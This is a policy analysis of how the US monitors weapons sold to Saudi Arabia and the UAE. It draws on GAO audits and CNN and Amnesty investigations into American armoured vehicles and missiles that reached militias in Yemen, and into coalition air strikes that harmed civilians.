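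| Thermal imagers | Enhanced monitoring | No checks by September 2011 |

From 2005 to 2010, companies shipped 8,757 portable night vision devices to the Gulf under 34 licences, not counting thermal imagers. The State Department checked nine of those licences, covering 2,242 devices, but one of the nine checks took place before licensing, so it checked only about a fifth of the devices after shipment. Still, it checked 26 percent of these licences, compared with 1.4 percent of Gulf licences overall, so it was clearly giving night vision devices extra attention.

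In Saudi Arabia, US officials inspected older equipment more closely than newer equipment. In early 2011, Pentagon staff spent five weeks visiting 29 sites to count more than 4,000 devices held by the National Guard, many of them second-generation models from the early 1990s. Since 2005, the State Department had licensed companies to sell more than 11,000 third-generation devices to the Saudi defence ministry. The ministry had to inventory these devices regularly, but American officials did not have to count them every year.

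Government sales also gave the Pentagon a way to apply pressure. Buyers had to submit a written plan for protecting their night vision devices within 30 days of accepting the contract. The Saudi defence ministry failed to do so, and in February 2011 the Pentagon stopped considering new sales of the devices to it. The Pentagon resumed considering them after the ministry supplied a plan in May. The UAE had bought more than 300 devices since 2008 without providing a plan for its main forces. In October 2011 Pentagon officials warned that future sales might suffer if the plan did not arrive by the end of the year. The UAE missed that deadline but signed a plan in March 2012. Both countries complied within months after the Pentagon put future sales of the devices in doubt, but the Pentagon had asked them only for a document.

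### What changed after the audit

The State and Defense departments agreed to bring their monitoring of night vision devices closer together. The State Department warned that it lacked the staff to check every export, although GAO had not asked for that. GAO later closed the recommendation as implemented, after the State Department had adopted standard licence conditions similar to those in government sales and Pentagon staff had joined some of its visits abroad. But GAO's account does not mention an American register of serial numbers, or a yearly count by American officials, for devices bought from companies.

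The Pentagon had meanwhile relaxed its rules. From October 2011, devices bought between 1991 and 2000 needed only one more count by serial number before they moved to routine monitoring. Part of the gap in Saudi Arabia would therefore close because Americans inspected the older devices less. GAO also found that similar military drones could get different levels of monitoring under the two programmes.

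The State Department adopted only part of what GAO recommended for Blue Lantern. It rejected a recommendation for guidance on when to start and close checks, but issued procedures in 2015. A year later, at GAO's suggestion, it added that staff should start post-shipment checks in a timely manner. GAO accepted this wording, although it is vague for a programme that had let three years pass. The department never agreed to require a visit to the buyer for every post-shipment check, and GAO closed that recommendation as not implemented in August 2016.

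Another recommendation that GAO closed as unimplemented was to check whether units receiving American-funded equipment had committed human rights abuses. It applied to Bahrain and Oman, since Saudi Arabia and the UAE pay for their own weapons.

The difference between the two programmes could soon affect more weapons. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, Congress ordered a review of which weapons now sold only through the US government could be sold directly by companies, according to the political news service Legis1. If the executive branch moved a missile to the commercial route, new purchases would fall outside Golden Sentry's yearly count. The State Department could still write inventory and storage requirements into the licence, but under Blue Lantern's present design, US officials would check compliance only if Washington selected that licence.

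## Retransfer of US weapons in Yemen

Golden Sentry and Blue Lantern mainly check weapons inside the buyer's country, but Saudi Arabia and the UAE fought in Yemen alongside local militias. In 2019, journalists traced American armoured vehicles to some of those militias and to the Houthis, the coalition's enemy. The United States had not consented to these transfers. American officials did not carry out a special check on the vehicles until 2020, although a photograph from 2015 showed Yemeni fighters riding on one.

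### How a buyer gets consent

A buyer that wants to transfer a weapon from a government sale can send its request to the State Department directly, through its embassy, or through the security cooperation office. Under the current DSCA manual, the buyer must describe the weapon, with serial numbers for significant military equipment, and state when it acquired the weapon and at what cost. It must also explain why it wants to transfer the weapon, who would receive it, and whether a middleman is involved.

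Section 3 of the Arms Export Control Act, titled *Eligibility for defense services or defense articles* in the U.S. Code, sets the main test for retransfers. The President may consent to the transfer of a weapon to another country only if the United States itself would transfer that weapon to that country. A Gulf buyer therefore cannot lawfully pass weapons to a government that Washington would refuse to supply. Beyond that test, the State Department decides each case on its merits.

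The proposed recipient has to sign assurances about use, retransfer and security. Its foreign ministry normally signs, because the signatory must be able to bind the whole government. DSCA's *Basic Retransfer Assurances of Participating Nations*, a form for joint purchases by NATO members, gives an idea of what the assurances contain. The new holder makes much the same promises as the original buyer, including a ban on onward transfers and a duty to admit American inspectors. If one recipient will pass the weapon to another, both must give assurances. The State Department will refuse the request if they cannot or will not name the final user, according to the DSCU textbook.

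This procedure suits transfers between governments much better than transfers to a militia, because a militia has no foreign ministry. The manual allows requests to arm non-state groups, and the State Department decides them case by case. If the recipient is a private entity, the government with legal jurisdiction over it must also give assurances. If the department applied that rule to a Yemeni militia, the UAE would need a signature from Yemen's recognised government, which some UAE-backed militias later fought.

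Congress gets 30 days' notice of a transfer if the weapons' original cost meets the thresholds used for new sales. Smaller transfers can go ahead without advance notice. In 2014 the Pentagon estimated the cost of 4,569 armoured vehicles for the UAE at $2.5 billion, or roughly $550,000 each. At that price, 20 vehicles would cost about $11 million, which is below the lower threshold of $14 million. The State Department could have let the UAE give them to an ally in Yemen, and Congress would have learned of it afterwards from a quarterly report.

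Lending a vehicle also counts as a transfer, because the rule covers possession as well as ownership, and the DSCU textbook adds "control". The application form includes a question about whether the transfer would be temporary or permanent. A buyer cannot avoid the rule by calling a militia its "agent", because the current manual limits that word to freight forwarders. An Emirati crew could drive Yemeni fighters to the front in an American vehicle without US consent, but the UAE would need consent to leave the vehicle with the fighters for a week.

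### CNN's first investigation and the missiles dropped by air

The best public evidence of unauthorised transfers comes from CNN's *U.S. Weapons Falling into Wrong Hands, Devastation Left in Yemen*, broadcast in February 2019. The correspondent Nima Elbagir travelled to the front and found mine-resistant, ambush-protected vehicles (MRAPs), heavy armoured trucks that shield their crews from roadside bombs. Some had stickers marking them as the property of a militia allied with the coalition.

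Elbagir's team traced those vehicles' serial numbers to Navistar, an American manufacturer, but this did not identify which government had handed the vehicles over. Another vehicle still had its export sticker, for a shipment from Beaumont, Texas, to Abu Dhabi. CNN also obtained the serial number of an MRAP that the Houthis held and matched it to the UAE's 2014 purchase. These last two vehicles are the strongest evidence in the broadcast because each had a documented link to the UAE as well as to an American factory.

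CNN had weaker evidence in other cases. Images showed American MRAPs in the city of Taiz with the Abu al-Abbas Brigade, a militia whose leader the US Treasury had designated as a terrorist in October 2017, according to Janes, the defence news service. The images could not show how the brigade got the vehicles. A man who said he belonged to a secret Houthi security unit told CNN that some American technology had already gone to Iran, where intelligence officers were studying it. The Houthi leadership denied that the unit existed. At an illegal arms market, a dealer had no American assault rifle to show the undercover team, but the team was told it could place a special order for one.

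The broadcast also covered TOW missiles, a type of guided anti-tank weapon. Coalition forces told CNN that Saudi Arabia had air-dropped some to Yemeni forces in 2015, and Saudi-backed media had celebrated the drop. Elbagir tried to find out who had used them, but local authorities blocked her interviews and her team eventually had to leave town. Air drops are particularly risky because the sender cannot be sure who will pick up the weapons, and Elbagir said the fighters on that front included a group linked to al-Qaeda.

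### Amnesty's evidence and CNN's return in October

On 5 February 2019 the human rights organisation Amnesty International published *When Arms Go Astray*, an investigation based on open sources such as news footage and social media. Amnesty compared the weapons seen in these sources with known sales to the UAE and identified American-made Oshkosh armoured vehicles among UAE-backed militias. It also reported that UAE-backed forces who ran detention facilities in southern Yemen, where former detainees had described torture, drove American armoured vehicles.

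CNN returned to the subject in October with an investigation that KVIA, a Texas television station, published online as *American weapons ended up in the wrong hands in Yemen*. By then the UAE had announced that it was reducing its forces, and separatists it supported had gone to war with Yemen's recognised government. Local journalists helped CNN film several MRAPs held by the separatists. One was a BAE Systems Caiman that the separatists had used against government troops in Shabwah province in August.

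CNN traced the Caiman to the 2014 sale to the UAE. A serial number on the air conditioning inside the vehicle led to a Mississippi company, which said it had supplied the part to BAE in 2010 under a US government subcontract. That is consistent with the Emirati vehicles having come from surplus US Army stocks. The serial number alone would not prove that this vehicle went to the UAE, though, because it only documents a stage before the sale.

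The October findings were more damaging to the UAE than the earlier ones, though the evidence on individual vehicles was no stronger. Fighters were now riding American vehicles into battle against Yemen's recognised government, which the coalition had gone to war to restore.

The UAE broke its promise to Washington with some, but not all, of the weapons it gave to militias. The US consent rule does not apply to Belgian machine guns or Emirati pistols, though other rules might. The table separates the weapons that the consent rule covers from those it does not.

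| Weapon | Who had it in Yemen | Evidence of a link to a Gulf state | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| **US-made** | | | |
| MRAP with export sticker | Armed group outside coalition control | Shipping destination was Abu Dhabi | CNN |
| MRAP | Houthis | Serial number matched the 2014 sale to the UAE | CNN |
| Caiman MRAP | Southern separatists | CNN traced it to the 2014 sale | KVIA |
| MaxxPro MRAP | Giants Brigade, a mostly Salafi militia | Video; the UAE had bought this model and backed the brigade | KVIA |
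| Oshkosh armoured vehicles | UAE-backed militias | Images; the UAE had bought this model | Amnesty International |
| TOW missiles | Yemeni forces | Coalition sources and Saudi-backed media | CNN |
| **Made elsewhere** | | | |
| Singaporean mortar on a South African vehicle | Militia | The UAE was the only buyer of this system | Amnesty International |
| Belgian light machine guns | Giants Brigade | Likely sold to the UAE | Amnesty International |
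| Emirati pistols | Forces running detention facilities | Made in the UAE | Amnesty International |

### How the three governments answered

Saudi Arabia did not respond to either investigation. The UAE did, and its defence relied on a different reading of the rule. In February a senior Emirati official denied any breach and told CNN that the Giants Brigade was "part of Yemeni forces" and under the UAE's "direct supervision". In October an official said that nobody had used American equipment without direct Emirati oversight, apart from four vehicles that the enemy had captured.

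The consent rule depends on who has the weapon, with no exception for supervision. An official who calls the fighters part of Yemen's forces has practically conceded that they are not the UAE's own officers or employees. The UAE might have had a better argument if it had enrolled them in its own army. The claim of supervision also became harder to believe once the Giants Brigade joined the separatists, as CNN reported. Either the UAE still supervised the brigade's vehicles and was overseeing an attack on the government it had promised to help, or its assurance was wrong.

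The four captured vehicles are a separate matter because a buyer that loses a vehicle in battle has not chosen to transfer it, although it may have failed to keep it secure. General Joseph Votel, who commanded US forces in the Middle East, raised the possibility of battlefield loss at a Senate hearing in February 2019, comparing the reports with cases in Iraq where partners were overrun and lost American equipment. Elbagir replied on air that the UAE had admitted knowingly giving vehicles to allied groups. They could both be right about different vehicles. But if the UAE had lent a militia a vehicle that the Houthis later captured, lending it would still have been a breach.

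Votel was firm that the United States had not authorised Saudi Arabia or the UAE to retransfer any of this equipment to others in Yemen. The Pentagon said the same and, after seeing CNN's findings, opened an investigation with the State Department. In September a Pentagon spokesperson described it as "ongoing". Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2019) complained in October that she had sent both departments detailed questions in February and that the only reply was a cursory acknowledgement from the State Department.

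At the end of October, somebody secretly filmed a Saudi ship unloading American weapons, including an Oshkosh armoured vehicle, at the Yemeni port of Aden. CNN's report on the footage, which KVIA republished as *Under shroud of secrecy US weapons arrive in Yemen despite Congressional outrage*, said the ship had switched off its tracking system after reaching Port Sudan in September. The coalition's spokesman said that only Saudi forces used the equipment and that reports of delivery to a third party were "unfounded". A State Department official said Washington did not prohibit Gulf forces from using American mine-resistant vehicles (MRAPs) in Yemen. That was a fair answer to this report, because the film showed weapons arriving in a war zone, which the rule on transfers allows, and did not show anyone handing them to a militia.

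### The focused verification checks

According to GAO's 2022 audit, officials from DSCA, the State Department and other agencies eventually carried out two focused verification checks, which are inspections prompted by a specific concern.

One check, which ran from 2019 into 2020, concerned an allegation that Saudi Arabia had airdropped two TOW missiles into Yemen and lost control of them. CNN dated the drop to October 2015, and GAO dates the allegation to 2018. The allegation therefore came at least two years and two months after the drop. The check began at least three years and two months after the drop and ended at least four years and two months after it. Each interval could have been about a year longer, because GAO gives only the years of the later events.

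It is unclear who raised the alarm in 2018. When CNN asked about the missiles for its February 2019 broadcast, the Pentagon said it had not known of the claim that Saudi Arabia used them in Yemen in October 2015. Either the claim had not reached the people who answered CNN, or the Pentagon's statement was wrong. Neither explanation is reassuring, because Saudi-backed channels had publicised the drop at the time.

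There may have been little left to examine by the time the check began. A missile fired in 2015 would have had no serial number left to read in 2019, so investigators would have had to rely on Saudi records and testimony. GAO's public account gives no result for this check.

The other check, in 2020, examined allegations that the UAE had transferred MRAPs to partners in Yemen without approval. Officials in the State Department's Bureau of Political-Military Affairs told GAO that they had "ultimately resolved the issue" and considered the matter closed.

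This check also came late. A photograph published with Janes' *US approves more surplus MRAPs for UAE* shows UAE-backed Yemeni fighters at Al-Anad air base on 4 August 2015, more than four years before the check. They are on an Oshkosh armoured vehicle flying the flag of the former South Yemen, which suggests that they were separatists. The photograph does not prove that the fighters had the vehicle to themselves, but it was a good reason to ask whether they did.

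DSCA told GAO that from 2015, when American support for the coalition began, to October 2021, there had been only one focused check and one compliance assessment visit in each country. The compliance visit to the UAE took place together with the vehicle check. In roughly the same period, the two governments signed Foreign Military Sales agreements worth $54.2 billion.

### What "resolved" leaves unknown

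The word could describe several outcomes. Officials may have found that the UAE had kept control of its vehicles and committed no breach. They may have found a breach and accepted a promise that it would not happen again. The UAE may have taken the vehicles back, or the State Department may have agreed to let the militias keep them. Such late consent would be awkward, because the law requires a buyer to obtain it before a transfer, but it would authorise the militias' possession from then on.

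GAO also did not publish how many vehicles the officials investigated, which groups had them, or whether any American saw one in Yemen. It removed some sensitive information about the State Department's internal decisions from the public version of its audit, so Congress may know more. The public cannot tell whether the government thinks the UAE broke its promise or whether the UAE faced any consequences.

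The timing of the next sale adds to the doubt. In November 2019 congressional sources told CNN that the US government had put the UAE's outstanding MRAP delivery on hold during the investigation. On 7 May 2020 DSCA announced that the State Department had approved the sale of 4,569 surplus MRAPs to the UAE for an estimated $556 million. The 2014 sale was for the same number, so this may have been a new version of that deal rather than an additional fleet. According to Janes, the Pentagon had already delivered at least 815 vehicles from the earlier sale.

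The allegations did not stop the UAE from getting approval for more MRAPs in the year of the vehicle check. GAO does not give the month of the check. If it came after the announcement, the State Department had approved a sale of the same kinds of vehicle while the allegations were still open. If it came before, the department was satisfied enough within about four months to approve the sale.

### Did the system work?

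There is a reasonable case that US end-use monitoring worked. Within days of a credible report, a senior general denied that Washington had consented to the transfers. Two departments investigated, and the government reportedly delayed a delivery. Officials inspected both countries' wider compliance as well as the disputed weapons, and the State Department says it investigated every allegation of unauthorised transfers in Yemen by the two governments. The law requires only reasonable assurance, to the extent practicable, and inspectors could not follow every truck across a front line.

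According to the DSCU textbook, a 2018 DSCA review found that unclear responsibilities within and between the Defense and State departments had made investigations "inefficient, ineffective, and insufficient". DSCA rewrote its reporting policy in 2019 and set up monthly meetings with the State Department. Some of the delay over the TOW missiles may date from before those changes.

But this case mostly concerns what officials did after they heard of a problem. Their record of detecting problems is poor. Reporters found serial numbers in a war zone, and Saudi-backed media had broadcast the missile drop, while the office responsible for the weapons in each buyer's capital was checking equipment that had stayed in the country. Jodi Vittori, a specialist in corruption and national security, wrote in *American Weapons in the Wrong Hands* (2019), a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, that citizens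 and legislatures in the two monarchies cannot oversee the war, so most information about transfers comes from outsiders. Vittori concluded that American agencies were clearly not monitoring sales adequately, and the evidence on transfers into Yemen supports that.

Deterrence also looks weak. In February 2019 the UAE learned that Washington denied consenting to the transfers and was investigating, but in August the separatists it supported were still driving American vehicles into battle. The UAE may have been unable to recover vehicles it had already handed over, which is a good reason to require consent before a transfer.

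### Later shipments and other wars

Accusations that the UAE arms foreign militias have continued, but many do not identify American weapons. In December 2025 the Saudi-led coalition said it had bombed arms shipments from the UAE at the Yemeni port of Mukalla, according to an AFP report in GPS Daily, *Saudi led coalition says targets arms shipments from UAE in Yemen*. The separatists had just advanced through large parts of the country. Saudi Arabia and the UAE are both major buyers of American weapons, but the coalition's claim did not establish that any of the cargo was American.

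Vittori noted a similar accusation that the UAE had shipped weapons to the Libyan commander Khalifa Haftar in violation of UN sanctions. She also described Saudi purchases of Croatian and Bulgarian arms for Syrian rebels, some of which ended up with Islamic State. These purchases let Saudi Arabia arm the rebels without needing American consent. Members of Congress have also opposed sales to the UAE because of its support for one side in Sudan's civil war. Arming a militia with weapons from any country can be grounds for refusing a buyer further sales, but it breaks the buyer's promise on transfers only if the weapons came from the United States.

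## Why inspections do not show how weapons are used

Reporters who found American armoured vehicles in Yemen could trace them by their serial numbers. But a bomb mostly destroys itself, and its fragments cannot show whether the air force that dropped it used it for a permitted purpose. An investigator would need to know what the crew was aiming at, what their commanders believed was there, and how much harm to civilians they expected. The buyer keeps that information in flight logs, target files and intelligence reports, which American officials do not see when they count missiles in a bunker.

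Routine monitoring, which covers aircraft and most bombs, can be even less direct. GAO's *Northern Triangle* (2022), an audit of US equipment in El Salvador, Guatemala and Honduras, describes two checks that officials recorded. In one, they looked at a social media post that showed a US-supplied plane being loaded with COVID-19 vaccines. In the other, they watched five helicopters fly during Independence Day celebrations. These checks did show how the equipment was being used, but only for purposes that any government would willingly make public.

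### What officials knew about strikes in Yemen

For its June 2022 audit, GAO asked the Pentagon and the State Department what they knew about how Saudi Arabia and the UAE used American weapons in Yemen. Pentagon officials said they had no mechanism for tracking how buyers use weapons from government sales. DSCA officials said neither routine nor enhanced monitoring was intended to show whether or how the two countries had used a weapon in Yemen.

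The US Military Training Mission in Riyadh did not track this either. Its officials told GAO that they generally did not consider how Saudi Arabia had used earlier purchases when they prepared new ones. Yet the same office drafts the embassy assessments that must cover the potential for misuse. GAO read four of these assessments for Saudi purchases. They mentioned that some of the bombs and other munitions could end up in Yemen, but only one covered the risk to civilians, and only briefly. In September 2021, GAO also asked for three assessments of sales to the UAE, but the State Department did not find them until June 2022.

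Pentagon policy at the time required officials to report signs of strikes on unlawful targets, but the offices in Riyadh and Abu Dhabi had filed no such reports about Yemen. The State Department, which investigates suspected breaches, could show GAO investigations of retransfers but none of misuse by Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates from fiscal year 2015 to 2021. The department objected that it had routinely looked into reports of civilian harm and violations of the laws of war, and it sent GAO more documents, but GAO kept its finding after reviewing them.

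The UN estimated that the coalition carried out about 23,000 air strikes over almost the same period, or nearly ten a day. That figure and the toll of more than 18,000 civilians killed or injured do not show which strikes involved American weapons or which were unlawful. But a UN team of experts had published detailed accounts of dozens of strikes that hit civilians, including hospital patients, wedding guests, mourners and children on buses. It is very unlikely that the two offices could find no sign of misuse in any of this. It is more likely that officials did not think looking for it was their job.

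Other parts of the government did study how the weapons were used. A classified 2021 report by the Defense Intelligence Agency covered the use of some equipment in Yemen and analysed trends in civilian casualties from 2015 to 2020. State Department officials followed public and classified reporting. But officials at Central Command, the US military headquarters for the Middle East, told GAO that they did not know how the offices in Riyadh and Abu Dhabi would get the information needed to judge a strike.

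### The school bus strike of August 2018

The coalition airstrike mentioned earlier, which killed more than 40 children, hit a bus full of schoolchildren in Dahyan, a town in northern Yemen, on 9 August 2018. About a week later, CNN reported that munitions experts had identified fragments from the scene as parts of a 500-pound laser-guided bomb made by the American company Lockheed Martin. The coalition at first called the strike legitimate. In September its investigators said that intelligence had placed Houthi leaders on the bus, but that an order to call off the attack had arrived too late. The coalition then accepted responsibility.

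This strike was unusually well documented. The public knew when and where it happened, who the victims were, who made the bomb and which side dropped it. An end-use inquiry would still have had to answer several questions.

- **Which sale did the bomb come from?** A maker's code can identify the factory. To find the contract, officials would have to match the fragments to production and shipping records. The terms could differ between a government sale and a commercial one, and between older and newer contracts.
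- **Which government dropped it?** The coalition accepted responsibility as a group, but each buyer makes its own promises to Washington.
- **What did the commanders know?** The inquiry would need the intelligence about the bus, the expected number of civilian casualties, and the times at which officers issued and received the order to stop.
- **Was it a breach?** Officials would have to decide whether a reckless or mistaken attack counts as use for an unauthorised purpose.

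Journalists had photographs of the fragments, American officials and companies had sales records, and the coalition had the flight records and orders. The standard terms let the United States verify reports of unauthorised use, so American officials had a contractual basis for asking Saudi Arabia or the UAE for the flight records and orders. The strike happened during the seven years for which the State Department could not show GAO any investigation of misuse.

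### Why civilian deaths do not prove a breach

The laws of war forbid attacks aimed at civilians, and attacks that commanders expect to cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain. Attackers must also take feasible precautions to limit civilian harm. A strike may be lawful even if it kills civilians, such as when a Saudi jet destroys a Houthi missile launcher and the blast kills a family next door. A pilot who knowingly bombs an empty school that has no military use violates these laws even if nobody dies. Investigators can use casualty counts to decide which strikes to examine, but they still have to work out what the commanders knew and intended.

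Proof of a war crime might not establish misuse under American rules either. The Arms Export Control Act does not mention human rights or define harm to civilians as misuse, according to GAO's *Human Rights* (2025), an audit of how officials respond when American weapons harm civilians. The standard terms include a sentence on humanitarian law but make clear that it adds no legal obligations. A lawyer could reasonably argue that a deliberate attack on civilians is never "legitimate self-defence", and a State Department fact sheet cited in the 2022 audit says that buyers should use American weapons in accordance with international law. But neither department had turned that principle into a test officers could apply.

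Neither department had defined "misuse" or "unauthorised use" when GAO examined their policies. Officials at both said that use that harms civilians would not necessarily count. DSCA said it expected a report about civilian harm only if an office had credible information that the buyer had violated the laws of war. That standard is difficult to meet without access to the buyer's target files, which the office does not have. An officer who heard about the school bus could decide that the facts were too uncertain to report, and nobody could easily show that the decision was wrong.

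The United States also vets foreign military units for gross violations of human rights. Unlike these two safeguards, that vetting does not cover weapons a government buys with its own money.

### How the coalition investigated itself

The coalition had its own investigators, the Joint Incidents Assessment Team, with members from the countries taking part in the war. A State Department adviser helped set it up. The team received complaints of civilian harm, examined the incidents and recommended ways to avoid similar ones.

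According to a March 2021 State Department cable cited by GAO, the team completed 219 investigations of coalition activity between 2015 and 2020 and reported on 48 of them in press briefings. It found the coalition responsible for civilian casualties in eight of those 48 and for damage to civilian property in four. It recommended compensation, as appropriate, in each of these cases. In two cases it recommended that the coalition hold officers legally accountable for breaking targeting procedures. By December 2021 the total had reached 233 investigations.

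The team sometimes found against its own side, as in the school bus case. But it had presented fewer than a quarter of its completed cases at press briefings, and at most a quarter of those ended with a finding against the coalition. The UN experts criticised how often the team blamed civilian deaths on "technical error" without any apparent change in how the coalition operated afterwards. They said this raised significant concerns about the coalition's commitment to humanitarian law. In September 2021 they concluded that individuals in the coalition, particularly from Saudi Arabia, may have carried out air strikes that amounted to war crimes. The next month, the UN Human Rights Council voted down a resolution to renew the experts' mandate.

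Despite its weaknesses, the team gave American officials useful leads. If a coalition body says that officers broke targeting procedures, American officials should ask whether those officers used an American bomb. State Department officials attended several of the team's briefings and sent its case numbers to Washington, but they could not show GAO that they had opened an end-use investigation as a result.

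### The officials' defence

Pentagon officials told GAO that tracking operational use would be extremely challenging. Buyers are sovereign states that vary in how much they are willing to share. DSCA officials were not sure that security cooperation offices should be responsible for reporting on strikes, because the offices have few monitoring staff and a limited view of the buyer's operations. Officials also said that the law did not require them to track where or how buyers used the weapons, because the monitoring programme focused on protecting American technology.

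Even the American advisers who worked with the Saudi military did not see most of its operations, partly because US policy and law limited what they could do. A former State Department adviser told GAO that the vast majority of civilian casualties caused by the coalition came from "dynamic" strikes, which pilots and commanders arrange at short notice, usually within a day. US Air Force officers had no access to the Saudi unit that ran these strikes. Officials who check weapons against a list of serial numbers are further from Saudi operations than the advisers were, so they could not have observed the strikes either.

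The argument explains why officials did not detect misuse, but not why they did not follow up when others reported it. In its reply to the *Northern Triangle* audit, the Pentagon said that information about misuse was more likely to come from third parties than from its own monitoring. GAO found that officials did not always act on such information. In 2018, for example, a newspaper reported that Honduran military police had used American-made rifles to injure and kill civilians. Neither the Pentagon nor the State Department investigated. State Department officials said it was unclear whether the rifles had come from a government or a commercial sale, but the US government handles both kinds of sale and was well placed to find out.

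The Pentagon also told GAO that it relied on buyers' assurances and that most problems were honest misunderstandings about when a buyer needs permission. Such a misunderstanding is plausible for a repair contract or a change of storage site, but much less so for an air strike. In Guatemala, the Pentagon concluded that the government had used US-supplied Jeeps to intimidate US embassy officials. The Jeeps fell outside Golden Sentry, and the officials learned of this use firsthand rather than through an inspection.

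Golden Sentry's public description is more ambitious than this defence. On its web page *Golden Sentry End Use Monitoring*, the Defense Security Cooperation Agency says the programme holds buyers accountable for the "proper use" of weapons. After the Jeep incident, the Pentagon told a member of Congress that it relied on Golden Sentry to investigate reports of violations and prevent repeats. Yet officials told GAO that they had not designed the programme to prevent or identify misuse. Section 40A also covers the purpose for which weapons are used, so a programme that checks only custody leaves part of the law unfulfilled unless someone else monitors use.

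### The State Department's 2023 guidance

In August 2023 the State Department tried to fill that gap with its Civilian Harm Incident Response Guidance, which it wrote in response to GAO's Yemen audit. The procedure started with harm to civilians, so nobody had to prove misuse before officials would look at a case. An incident qualified if it killed at least one civilian, injured a substantial number, or badly damaged civilian buildings. GAO describes three stages:

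1. **Incident analysis.** Officials decided whether it was more likely than not that the incident had harmed civilians and that an authorised foreign government had used American equipment in it. If not, they closed the case.
2. **Policy impact assessment.** They looked for possible violations of international law, the end-use terms or an export licence. They then identified what the law required the United States to do, such as reporting to Congress, and what else it could do.
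3. **Action.** The responsible bureaus wrote a plan, got approval for it inside the department and shared it with other agencies.

The school bus strike would probably have passed the first stage easily because of the fragments and the coalition's admission. In the second stage, named officials would have had to answer the harder legal questions.

The department expected to finish each case within two months. Here is where the reports stood on 4 April 2025, about 20 months after the procedure began:

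| Status | Reports |
|---|---|
| Closed in stage 1 | 54 |
| Waiting for stage 1 to begin | 473 |
| Under active review in stage 1 | 98 |
| In stage 2 | 2 |
| In stage 3 | 7 |
| **Total** | **634** |

Officials had not completed any case within two months, and some had been open for nearly a year. Most of the reports concerned the war between Israel and Hamas, and one source had submitted 472 incidents at once. GAO does not say how many concerned Saudi Arabia or the UAE. The number may well be small, because the truce in Yemen was more than a year old when the procedure began.

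Officials estimated that each case took about 100 hours. At that rate, the 473 waiting reports alone would keep five full-time staff busy for nearly five years. In December 2024 the team had about five permanent staff, plus contractors, interns and borrowed colleagues. Some cases would close early, which would shorten the work, but the department was clearly going to miss its own deadline.

The procedure also accepted reports only from US government employees. An official could forward a news article or a report by a human rights group, but nobody had the job of searching for them. Much of the evidence on the school bus came from journalists, so an American official would have had to notice it and send it in. GAO recommended letting outsiders submit allegations, and the department replied that considering them would be impractical. That was probably true with its existing staff, since Airwars,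 a group that records civilian harm, had counted more than 8,000 incidents in the war between Israel and Hamas alone.

*State's Program for Responding to Civilian Harm Caused by American Weapons*, an article on the legal and policy website Just Security, pointed out that the programme had not produced even a plan of action for any case that officials found credible. It argued that the State Department should keep the programme anyway. That was sensible, since most of the delay came from too few staff and an unexpectedly large war.

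In December 2025 the department told GAO that it no longer implemented the guidance, which no statute required and which it did not expect to have enough resources to carry out. In January 2026 it added that it still tracked incidents of civilian harm to inform its reviews of arms sales. This tracking could affect a future sale to Saudi Arabia, but officials no longer have to complete a legal assessment of a reported incident and reach a decision. GAO still lists its 2022 recommendation on investigating misuse in Yemen as implemented, based on the guidance that the department has since abandoned.

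In its 2023 policy on arms sales, the Biden administration also promised "appropriate monitoring" of how buyers used American weapons. State Department officials told GAO that their existing processes met this requirement, so they created no new ones. The Trump administration rescinded the policy in March 2025.

### The study of Golden Sentry

GAO's November 2022 *Northern Triangle* audit recommended that the Pentagon evaluate whether Golden Sentry gives reasonable assurance that buyers use equipment only for its intended purpose, and plan how to fix any deficiencies. The Pentagon agreed, and GAO made this a priority recommendation, but it was still open in 2026.

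It is unclear how far the work has progressed. In December 2025 Pentagon officials told GAO that they were working with the State Department "to implement a study" of the programme, much as they had said in September 2024. But GAO reports in its updates on the Yemen audit that a study the Pentagon commissioned on the scope of its end-use monitoring "was completed in 2025" and may lead to changes. There may be two studies, or the officials may have meant that they were deciding how to act on a finished one. GAO has not published findings or a plan for fixing deficiencies.

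The Pentagon has also not finished the guidance that GAO requested in June 2022 on how to report strikes against anything other than legitimate military targets. It agreed to write the guidance, but six months later DSCA removed the words about legitimate military targets from its instructions. The Pentagon issued a broader instruction on civilian harm in December 2023, and by July 2024 its officials were meeting the State Department monthly to discuss reports about allies and partners. In February 2026 they told GAO they were still reviewing their guidance, partly to make sure it matched the administration's priorities.

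Fewer people are now available to do this work. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told Congress that nine of the ten people who worked on reducing civilian harm at the command had moved to other positions within the past year (Stars and Stripes, May 2026). The Pentagon had also agreed in 2022 to assess whether its training and advice had helped Saudi Arabia and the UAE harm fewer civilians, but its officials told GAO in March 2026 that they had had to shift priorities.

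## What happens after a suspected violation

An American officer in Riyadh or Abu Dhabi who suspects a breach must report it immediately to the State Department, DSCA and the regional US command. The State Department must then decide whether the buyer violated its agreement, whether to tell Congress, and whether to act. The law sets a low threshold for telling Congress, but the department has rarely done so.

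### From the embassy to Washington

State Department officials told GAO for its 2025 audit that they did not expect to hear about every potential violation, but they had never written down which ones offices should report. They also disagreed: one official thought offices should report any failure to meet the security standards for weapons under enhanced monitoring, while another thought an office could deal with a hole in a fence by itself.

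Local offices use their own judgement about when to report a suspected violation. Officials in four countries said that if they found a storage door without the required lock, they might ask the buyer to fix it before reporting anything. That is sensible for a lock, but a Pentagon official said that offices might also avoid reporting badly secured night vision devices, because a formal report could disrupt relations with the buyer. That temptation is presumably strong in the Gulf, where the same offices manage very large sales.

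DSCA enters the reports it receives in its central record and shares them with the State Department. Both learned of most incidents at about the same time, but the department learned of 17 more than a month after DSCA did. In one case, DSCA, the regional command and the local office spent over a year gathering facts before they told the department. Reports also did not always reach staff in the department's Office of Regional Security and Arms Transfers, which investigates them. One official there had learned of some incidents only by reading DSCA's record, and some investigators had no access to the email account that receives the reports.

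Investigators usually ask the local office, the State Department's intelligence bureau or other agencies for the facts, and consult the department's lawyers. If they think the evidence is strong enough, they write a memo to the under secretary for arms control and international security, who decides whether the violation was substantial. No step has a deadline. The investigators' office has done this work since about 2019, but as of September 2025 the department's manual did not assign it to anyone.

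### What the State Department must tell Congress

Section 3 of the Arms Export Control Act imposes two reporting duties on the President, who has delegated them to the Secretary of State.

| | Section 3(c) | Section 3(e) |
|---|---|---|
| Promises covered | Purpose, transfer and security | Transfer only |
| How serious | Substantial violations | Any unauthorised transfer |
| How certain | A violation "may have occurred" | A transfer "has been made" |
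| How soon | "Promptly" | "Immediately" |

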